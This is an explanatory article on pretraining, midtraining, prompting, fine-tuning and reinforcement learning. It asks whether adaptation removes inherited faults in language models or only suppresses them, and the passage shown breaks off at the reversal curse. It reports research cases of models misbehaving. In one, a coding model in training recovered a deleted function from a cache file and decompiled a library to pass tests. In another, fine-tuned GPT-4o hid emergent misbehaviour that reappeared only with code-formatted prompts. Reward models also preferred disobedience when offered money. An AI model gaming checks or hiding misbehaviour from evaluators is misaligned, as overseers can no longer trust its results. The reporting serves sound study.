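# Can prompting and fine-tuning remove the failures a language model inherits from pretraining?

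## How a language model is trained and then adapted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software. Developers build the models in stages. The first, pretraining, fits the network to a very large body of existing text, mostly from the web. Later stages turn the pretrained network into a product that answers questions, turns down some requests and works through problems step by step.

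A language model picks up faults as well as skills in pretraining, because the human writing it learns from contains popular errors and prejudices. Developers mostly deal with these faults afterwards, by instructing the model or training it further, and their methods have improved very fast since 2022. Whether these methods remove the faults or only hide them is disputed, and hard to judge without knowing what each stage does to the model.

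### Pretraining

A program cuts text into tokens for the network. Tokens are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 100,000 or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again.

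Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the pretraining loss (the number that training tries to make small) as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training data $D$, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token, $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of weights. At each position, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adds up these values and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. A large pretraining run does this over trillions of tokens.

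The training loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but the right answer is 10 cents, since the notebook then costs $2.10. If the puzzle appears a thousand times in the training data, followed by "20 cents" 700 times and "10 cents" 300 times, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies. The best possible predictor therefore gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of about 0.6. A model that put 99% on the right answer and 1% on the wrong one would have an average loss of about 3.2.

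Pretraining can still teach a model facts. The wrong answer to a question may come mostly from forum posts and the right one mostly from textbooks, and a model gets a lower loss by predicting differently for each kind of document than by blending the two. So the model tends to learn both answers, along with cues for which one comes next.

The model at this stage, called the base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the puzzle, it might add a second exercise about an eraser. In an example Lambert prints, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the correct name, George W. Bush, and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and bits of calendar trivia.

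### Midtraining

Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and adaptation. It keeps the next-token loss but uses less general web text and more code, mathematics, long documents, and questions with answers. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, based on hearsay, to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description and notes that it has no widely accepted definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that still includes some general text and is typically smaller than pretraining but larger than the fine-tuning that follows.

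The best-documented example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, code and intermediate versions of its models along with the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. A base model trained this way has already seen many worked answers, so it might well continue the notebook puzzle with a solution. This makes it harder to claim that a skill or fault "comes from pretraining", because it may come from a late phase with carefully chosen data.

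The choice of text at this point can matter a good deal. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred small models from scratch to see what each stage adds. In one comparison, they took a model with 1 billion weights, trained one copy on a further 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, and gave another copy no further training. They then fine-tuned both on the same 100,000 worked problems. The copy with the extra training solved 19% of a set of grade-school problems, and the other solved 6%. Replacing 8 billion of the mathematical tokens with general web text raised the score to 21% after the same fine-tuning, apparently because the model then forgot less of what it had learned before. These models are tiny by current standards, and the gap may be smaller in large ones.

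### Prompting

Prompting adapts a model by changing its input text, and it takes the fewest resources of any adaptation method. It uses no training signal and does not change the weights. It works because the network computes each token's probability from the preceding tokens, so a different beginning makes different continuations likely.

If the notebook puzzle comes at the end of a page of correctly solved problems, a base model will probably supply an answer, because every other problem on the page is followed by one. If the solved problems set up an equation first, the model might write that the pen costs p, that p + (p + 2) = 2.20, and that p is therefore 0.10. If they consist of one-word answers, it may well write "20 cents". The model could already produce either answer, and the prompt only changed their relative probabilities.

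This style of use spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Commercial systems still rely on it, even after all their other training. The company running a chatbot usually places a hidden "system prompt" before the conversation to supply information such as the date. Lambert notes that this prompt can also patch the model's behaviour. The patch works only while the prompt is present, because the prompt doesn't change the model itself.

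### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining and midtraining. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of the responses its developers want. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the data are prompts paired with chosen responses. Training counts the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to answer users rather than predict their questions. Developers also use smaller step sizes. In OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the largest was thirty times smaller than in pretraining.

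After this stage, the model answers the notebook puzzle, perhaps with "The pen costs 20 cents" or "The pen costs 10 cents", and then stops. Fine-tuning changes the format reliably, but the content is less reliable because even a million examples cover only a small fraction of what users will ask, and the other answers depend on what the model generalises from those examples. In principle, fine-tuning can change any behaviour, since it can adjust every weight. But its training signal is a token-by-token comparison with one particular text, which carries no information about why that text is better than the alternatives.

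The examples used in post-training are sometimes written by other models. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for post-training, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe released by the Allen Institute in 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by earlier models such as GPT-4o. A new model that imitates those models' answers can pick up their mistakes, including ones they inherited from their own pretraining.

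### Preference learning

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference learning builds on that. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Developers then train a reward model, normally a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They fit it to the raters' choices on the assumption that the chance of preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

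$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and an option that scores 2 points higher than the other has a probability of about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the chosen option's probability over all the recorded choices.

Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model, now written $\pi$, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to maximise

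$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it was when this stage began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ averages, over the responses the new model writes, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. Responses that the starting model would almost never have produced therefore add heavily to the penalty, which $\beta$ scales. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

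Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained too hard to raise its scores produces text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty preserves the model's skills, but it also preserves anything else the reward does not discourage, including faults the raters never noticed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model's probabilities. DPO uses this solution to turn each recorded choice into a loss on the language model.

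Unlike imitation, this training signal covers a whole response at once and includes examples of what to avoid, so it suits tone, length, tact and when to refuse. On the notebook puzzle, the model might now write that the pen costs 10 cents and invite the user to check that $2.10 and $0.10 make $2.20. It might also write a warm, well-laid-out explanation of why the pen costs 20 cents. If enough raters skipped the arithmetic, the second kind of answer got higher scores in training.

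### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at each problem, usually writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before the answer. A checker gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the training program makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less probable. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the model to imitate. Tülu 3 introduced the name in late 2024, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made the method famous.

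A model trained this way might first guess 20 cents for the puzzle, calculate that the notebook would then cost $2.20 and the total would be $2.40, reject the guess, and solve the equation. Habits like trying an answer and testing it can develop during this training simply because attempts that include them succeed more often.

Checkable tasks go well beyond arithmetic. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes one design. An agent removes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests check whether it succeeded. A pleasant tone doesn't help the model pass, but the tests reward any solution that does. Cursor caught its model recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and, in another case, decompiling a compiled library to reconstruct its interface.

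This training signal has two limits. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is little to reinforce. And there is no ready way to check answers to many of the questions on which human writing is misleading, such as those about health or history. Developers fill part of that gap by using language models as graders, but training then relies again on a judge that can be wrong.

By 2026 these steps no longer formed a simple sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. A single student model then generates its own text and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to the experts' probabilities for that text. According to Lambert's textbook, DeepSeek-V4 was trained with more than ten experts.

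### How large each stage is

Post-training looks small next to pretraining when measured in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token counts for the smaller Olmo 3 model and for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a set of models with 6.9 billion weights, built to test whether writing about AI in the pretraining text affects how a model later behaves. It did, and the effect persisted after post-training.

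| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens, including long documents | Post-training tokens | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | about 45 billion | 0.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |
| 6.9B research models | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion, plus 270,000 preference pairs | 0.7% |

Fine-tuning has been growing, however. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) treats 33 billion tokens as a short fine-tuning run and 100 billion, the size of Olmo 3's whole main midtraining mix, as a full one. Token counts are also a poor measure of the scale of reinforcement learning, and computing time is a better one, because the model writes most of the text itself and may make many long attempts at each problem.

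Post-training's share of processor time has grown within two years. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million hours of processor time for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% of the total. For DeepSeek R1, built on the same base model, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 hours, about 5% of the pretraining figure. The Olmo team spent roughly 47 days on their 32-billion-weight base model and 9 on its first round of post-training. They then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, using about 12% as much processor time as the initial pretraining phase.

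Some developers now use more computation to post-train a model than was used to pretrain it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports this for Composer 1.5. Only outside estimates are available for the largest companies. Lambert reproduces one by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later figures are projections, and a smaller share need not mean a smaller pretraining run, since total computing grew enormously. Even with a wide margin of error, post-training can no longer be safely described as a minor addition to pretraining.

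Experiments give some support for the shift. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested ways of dividing a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A small budget was best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, at least when the model had to answer correctly in one try. When one success in sixteen tries was enough, more pretraining could still be the better choice.

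None of these figures shows where in the model post-training takes effect. A model that has worked through a million graded problems and now gets the notebook puzzle right may have lost its tendency to answer "20 cents". Or it may still have that tendency but have learned to check its answer, in which case the error may return when a user demands an answer in one word. Post-training is improving quickly in either case, but it may not remove the faults that come from pretraining.

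## What an inherited failure is and what would count as removing it

An inherited failure is a fault in an adapted model whose cause lies in pretraining. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, introduced the term "catastrophic inheritance" for the harm that flawed pretraining data does to a model's later uses. They wrote it as

$$\mathrm{CI} = g\big(D_{\text{down}},\; f(D_{\text{up}}, M, A_{\text{up}}),\; A_{\text{down}}\big)$$

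Here $f$ is the pretrained model, made by training a network $M$ on pretraining data $D_{\text{up}}$ with a method $A_{\text{up}}$. The function $g$ gives the harm after developers adapt that model with their own data $D_{\text{down}}$ and method $A_{\text{down}}$. Nobody can compute $g$, so the formula is only notation, but it correctly shows that the harm depends on both stages. The same flaw in the pretraining text may do a lot of damage after one kind of fine-tuning and very little after another.

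Their examples include an image tool that gave a student lighter skin and blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot, and GPT-3.5, whose accuracy dropped by about 18% on medical questions in languages other than English. They also warn that fine-tuning may hide such faults only superficially. These two faults need different repairs, because the image tool had learned something it shouldn't have, while GPT-3.5 probably hadn't learned enough.

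### Five kinds of failure

The same wrong answer can have different causes. A model that answers "20 cents" to the notebook puzzle might have any of five faults.

| Kind of failure | How it leads to "20 cents" | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present but unused | The model can solve the equation but answers at once | It gets the puzzle right when it writes out its steps |
| Missing knowledge or skill | The model can't do the algebra | It fails in every format, and a few worked examples don't help |
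| Wrong rule (misgeneralisation) | The model subtracts the second price from the total, which works when the notebook costs exactly $2 | It fails whenever a problem says "more than", including in puzzles nobody has written about |
| Human error learned correctly | Most of the training text says "20 cents" | It makes the mistakes people make, and does better when the prompt looks like a textbook |
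| Unwanted tendency | The user suggested 20 cents, and the model goes along with users | Its answer changes with the user's suggestion |

Separating an unused ability from a missing one requires defining what it means for a model to have an ability it doesn't show. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if prompting or a little fine-tuning can get it to do the task well quickly compared with learning it from scratch. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) measured a similar idea by dividing a model's accuracy on a new kind of question by the accuracy it reached after training on that kind. A model that scores 60% and could reach 90% after this training has an "elicitation" of two thirds. The remaining third is unused ability, and the 10% of questions it still gets wrong after training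 are beyond it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the training can also teach new facts and skills, so they capped it at 650 examples. Any such cap is somewhat arbitrary, so the line between unused and missing ability is blurry.

Shah and colleagues define misgeneralisation as a situation in which two settings of a network's weights both do well on the training data but behave differently on new inputs. Training can produce either one, depending on the network's built-in biases and on chance. In one example, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". The samples fitted both the rule "ask for whatever you don't know" and the rule "always ask something first".

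A system that has learned a wrong rule may be incompetent on new inputs, or it may competently do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of the second kind of failure, including a game-playing agent that could still solve new levels but no longer went for the coins it had learned to collect. The difference matters for repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of the world and a learned measure of success. A better world model would reduce the system's blunders, but if the measure of success is biased, it would also make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

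A model can also learn a wrong rule from fine-tuning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts arranged so that each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, gave the right answer 94% of the time when a question used its own area's pattern and 40% of the time when it used another area's. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern barely changed the result (93%). The paper gives the example of a model that still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". Both the base and instruction-tuned versions learned the rule, which came entirely from the fine-tuning data.

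When a model learns a human error from text, by contrast, the training has worked as designed. More text of the same kind will only make the model better at predicting the error, whereas more varied data often corrects a wrong rule. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small game where shields are useful only while monsters are around. Agents that had played only short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, while agents that had played longer games mostly stopped.

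An unwanted tendency, such as rudeness or flattery, differs from all of these because it shows up in many answers and can't be captured by a list of bad outputs. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) used an impolite version of Llama 3.1 8B to test methods for making a model forget. One method lowered a measure of how much of the targeted answers could be recovered, from 0.219 to 0.042, but the score for forgetting the impoliteness itself rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model had lost particular rude answers but could still easily produce others.

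Real faults often belong to more than one kind. Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on ordinary pairs of good and bad responses and found that many favoured what an internet-like persona would say over what the instruction asked for. Offering "$100" for disobeying an instruction was often enough to make a reward model prefer disobedience. This was a wrong rule, because the fine-tuning data fitted both "follow the instruction" and "sound like a person online", but the persona itself came from the human text used in pretraining.

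### Counting letters and repeating myths

For years, large models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is tokenisation. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokeniser splits the plain word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and that the word and its variants with other capitals, spaces and punctuation use 22 different tokens in all. The network receives a number for each token instead of its letters, so it has to learn the spelling of every token from indirect evidence.

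Missing knowledge of the letters in each token can't fully explain why models miscount them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts add up across tokens: "str" has one r, "aw" has none and "berry" has two. A model that had memorised the counts for each token would only need to sum them. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested seven models, the best of them GPT-4o, and found that counting accuracy was barely correlated with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05 on average). It was more strongly correlated with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position, and they tended to make more mistakes on words with longer tokens.

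*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 2 to 9 billion weights that had to give the count as their very next token. The models did little better than chance. Yet a simple classifier that read their internal activity at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words the classifier had not been trained on. The last layers then pushed the output towards a default answer. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, nearly always answered "1".

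So these models had much of the information and didn't use it. Stronger models do better. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time in tests by Uzan and Pinter, who note that telling a model to spell the word out can reduce such errors somewhat. Very small models seem to lack the skill of counting letters as well as the information. Rabe and colleagues trained two models with about 800 million weights on the same data in the same order, and built the spelling of each token into one model's input. That model counted correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other, but it was still wrong on most words. The same mistake can therefore come from a missing skill in one model and an unused ability in another.

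A popular myth is easier to classify. If a model writes that people use only a tenth of their brains, it has probably learned accurately a mistake that people make. Putting the question in the middle of a neuroscience chapter would help to check this. If the model answers correctly there, the failure also counts as an unused ability, and a suitable prompt or some fine-tuning might fix it. If the model doesn't answer correctly in any setting, it lacks the fact and needs a source for it.

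### Copying the wrong name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model that writes "John" has copied the name that appeared twice. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (October 2026) traced this error through the pretraining of Pythia, a family of small open models whose makers released 154 training snapshots of each model.

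Early in training, the models got worse at the task. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the model with 160 million weights ranked the right name above the wrong one in only 31.7% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with 410 million and 1 billion weights fell to 29.3% and 36.3%, and all three later recovered to nearly 100%. The dip also appeared in nine more runs with a different random seed, data order or starting weights. Meanwhile, the smallest model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the dip.

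To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They picked out the heads that seemed to do harm (21 of 144 in the smallest model) and replaced each one's output with its average on sentences where no name repeats. On new sentences, this raised the right name's score relative to the wrong one by 0.80, about as much as the model's average bias towards the wrong name. The two larger models improved less. The researchers then changed which name these heads read at its first mention, and the heads' support moved to the substituted name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

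In the finished model, another head lowers the repeated name's score. At the low point, this head did almost nothing and put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later, it put 85% there. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's final weights into the early model, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Across the three models, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap in scores between the low point and the end of training.

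The early error is a wrong rule, roughly "continue with the name that keeps coming up", which is presumably a decent guess in much ordinary text. Further pretraining corrected it without anyone targeting it or needing to know about it, so more pretraining can remove some confusions.

It is hard to say how far this extends. These are small models on a narrow task, and the error appeared and disappeared within the first few percent of training, so a model adapted after pretraining would not have inherited it. At its low point, the smallest model also usually ranked some other word above both names, so this was a preference between two unlikely continuations. Related reversals appeared in GPT-2 and OLMo models, but Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that the same mechanism causes them, and they don't know why copying develops first.

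### How to show that a failure is inherited

The easiest way to check whether a failure is inherited is to compare an adapted model with its base model. Datta and colleagues did this for letter counting. Instruction tuning changed the models' default answers, which often alternated between "1" and "2", but the models still scored only around 40%, and their last layers suppressed the right count in much the same way as the base models' did. This shows that the fault was there before post-training.

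The comparison can wrongly suggest that a failure was inherited, or that it wasn't. A base model needs differently worded prompts, so it may fail only because it didn't treat the text as a question. It may also show no fault because the prompt didn't trigger it. When both models fail, post-training might still have created the fault anew, for example by training the model to imitate the answers of another model that has it. Comparing the mechanisms, as Datta and colleagues did, makes that less likely. Published base models have often been through midtraining, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

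Swapping fine-tuning data between base models gives stronger evidence, and researchers have done this for human-like reasoning biases. Suppose researchers fine-tune base models A and B separately on datasets X and Y, producing four models. If A makes a certain error 30% of the time after X and 28% after Y, while B makes it 12% and 11% of the time, the error rate depends mainly on the base model. If the rates were 30% and 12% for A and 29% and 11% for B, it would depend mainly on the fine-tuning data. This design can't show which feature of A causes the error, because A and B usually differ in pretraining text, tokeniser, size and random starting weights. It can also miss a fault that both base models share equally, as they might well if both were pretrained on the same web text.

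Only an experiment that changes the pretraining data and nothing else can show that particular text causes a fault. The study of writing about AI in pretraining text did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. In their spelling experiment, Rabe and colleagues instead tested the design of the network by holding the data fixed and changing the input layer.

Such experiments need several runs per condition, because chance can produce large differences between runs. In Dahiya and Blondin's nine extra runs, accuracy at the low point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Each run requires a full pretraining, so researchers mostly do these experiments on small models. A positive result shows that the text can cause the fault. Researchers can only infer whether it did so in a particular commercial model, because the model's makers keep the data secret.

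### Four tests of removal

When a developer trains against a failure and it stops appearing, the training may have either suppressed the failure or removed it. A suppressed failure no longer shows on ordinary inputs, but what produces it is still in the model. If the failure was removed, neither new inputs nor brief further training will bring it back.

The contrast comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from a model's weights from suppressing what the model outputs. It notes that many researchers regard retraining from scratch without the data as the "gold standard" of removal. That standard works for a document but is hard to apply to a bias spread across millions of documents, because nobody can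 list what to leave out.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes a ladder with three levels. At the lowest the outputs have stopped, at the next the internal representation is weaker, and at the top the knowledge has truly gone. For failures in general, four tests of increasing strictness are useful:

1. The failure does not appear on the usual test.
2. It does not appear on reworded or unusual inputs.
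3. It does not return after brief training on something unrelated.
4. No trace of the mechanism remains inside the network.

**The usual test.** Suppose a developer runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a model has no failures in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would pass this test 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

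The bound also holds only for inputs like those the developer sampled. A developer who samples three hundred answers to the same eight questions learns a good deal about those questions but little about how the model handles others. A famous test question is even weaker evidence, because developers and their training data adapt to it. Rabe and colleagues report that many models now get "strawberry" right, but that recent ones still fail on small variations of the question.

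**Reworded and unusual inputs.** Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that test results can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misbehaviour on the standard questions fell almost to zero. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, as in the original training, misbehaviour was about ten times as common, at 0.41%. At that rate, 300 trials in the right format would still have a 29% chance of missing it. The fault came from fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how a fault can go undetected but doesn't measure how often pretraining faults do. This kind of testing is also never complete, because nobody can try every unusual input.

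If a mechanism is intact but suppressed, a small change to the weights, such as brief training on unrelated data, may restore it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined this in networks that represent logical clauses, where researchers can see which weights encode what. After one clause was erased, training on unrelated clauses brought it back, and the weights moved back along almost exactly the path they had taken during the erasure.

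*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested unlearning methods with an attack meant to recover hidden knowledge. For facts learned in pretraining, the attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy after every tested method that left the model's other abilities largely intact.

When a failure returns after further training, researchers need a control to tell whether it was there all along, because the new training might have taught it again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) provides the right comparison, a model retrained without the data in question. Harmless fine-tuning should not bring out the forgotten content in that model, so if the same fine-tuning brings it out in the "unlearned" model, the content was still there. For inherited failures this control is usually too expensive, and researchers have to use a different model that never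 showed the failure.

Removing a failure could mean leaving no trace of it inside the network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found that most approximate unlearning methods left information recoverable in the middle layers even though the outputs suggested it had been deleted.

However, finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the early model's activity that indicated whether a name was a repeat, but deleting it made the copying error worse. Researchers also can't search for a mechanism they haven't thought of, so a search that finds nothing can rule out only known mechanisms.

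This test can also be too strict. The finished Pythia models still have the copying heads, but the harm from those heads has mostly faded, and in the smallest model they eventually came to help. Copying a name is often correct. A sensible version of the test would count the failure as removed if nothing in the network still makes the wrong answer more likely on these inputs, even if the parts that once did so remain.

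### Whether removal matters

If suppression is reliable, the difference between suppressing a failure and removing it arguably doesn't matter, because only a model's outputs reach anyone. A model that would otherwise answer "20 cents" but always checks its arithmetic gives its users correct prices. Ordinary competence may already involve a lot of suppression, since the Pythia models got the naming task right partly by developing an attention head that counteracts the wrong name.

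Removal doesn't guarantee good outputs either. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him, because models generalise. Attempts at deeper removal can also damage the model. Two of the methods in *LLM Persona Unlearning* damaged the impolite model so badly that only 19 of its 250 responses could still be judged after one method, and only 3 after the other.

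The case for removing a failure instead of suppressing it is that developers can only measure how reliably it is suppressed on the inputs they think to test, and it is most likely to appear on the others. Suppression also depends on the weights staying the same, but companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for under 20 cents, weakened a model's safety training.

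Whether it is enough to suppress a failure rather than remove it depends on who controls the model and how much harm one failure could do. Suppression is enough for a chatbot that miscounts letters and that only its developer can retrain, and removal would be wasted effort. But if a failure could do serious harm even once, or if strangers will train the model further, its absence on the usual test is weak evidence of safety. The developer would want to know at least that the failure doesn't appear on unusual inputs or return after further training.

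## What prompting can correct

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't remove a failure from the model, but it can keep the failure from appearing in the output. How well this works depends on what caused the failure and what text the prompt adds.

### How a prompt changes an answer

Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task or a fact from its prompt and uses it. The text added to the prompt can be instructions, worked examples, documents or the model's own reasoning, and each is suited to correcting a different kind of failure.

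Instructions describe the answer the developer wants. They work well for correcting unwanted tendencies and some errors learned from human text, because the training text usually includes better writing too, and the instruction makes the model more likely to produce it. Worked examples demonstrate a task and its format, which helps when the model has an ability but doesn't use it. Examples can also mislead the model, as when sample dialogues led DeepMind's Gopher to output the question "What's 6?".

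Supplying documents helps when a model lacks knowledge. Many products run a search first and paste the passages it finds into the prompt, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it.

Chain of thought helps when a model can do each step of a task but not all of them at once. The model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Once it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and all the layers can work on it again.

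### Making a base model act like an assistant

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested how much of a tuned assistant's behaviour a prompt can reproduce. They first measured what tuning changes. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 instructions, then checked how the base model ranked the chat model's token at each position. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that tuning had made much more likely were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

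They then wrote a 1,011-token prompt with a general description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples in the style of a commercial chatbot. In one example, a user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the response offers sympathy, a warning and better suggestions. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

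| Model | Base model, bare template | Base model, three examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A different set of three examples gave Mistral 4.64, so the result didn't depend on one lucky choice. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 with eight examples. Its factual accuracy score rose from 3.14 to 4.16. The prompt didn't contain the facts needed to answer the test questions, so the base model must have had many of them already. Tuning seems to have done harm in one case, where the tuned Mistral denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the prompted base model gave the new one.

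The token counts make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. Lin and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's words up to each position, so the base model never had to find the right opening itself. A single early token can determine whether an answer is a refusal or a set of instructions. The graders may also have rewarded the polished style that the examples were written to imitate. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need tuning, and developers have since put much of their effort into these areas.

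For ordinary conversation, a prompt of a page and a half had most of the effect of fine-tuning on thousands of examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* treats such a prompt as a short program that adapts a frozen model, so its length in bits can be compared with the length of a fine-tuning dataset.

### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A".

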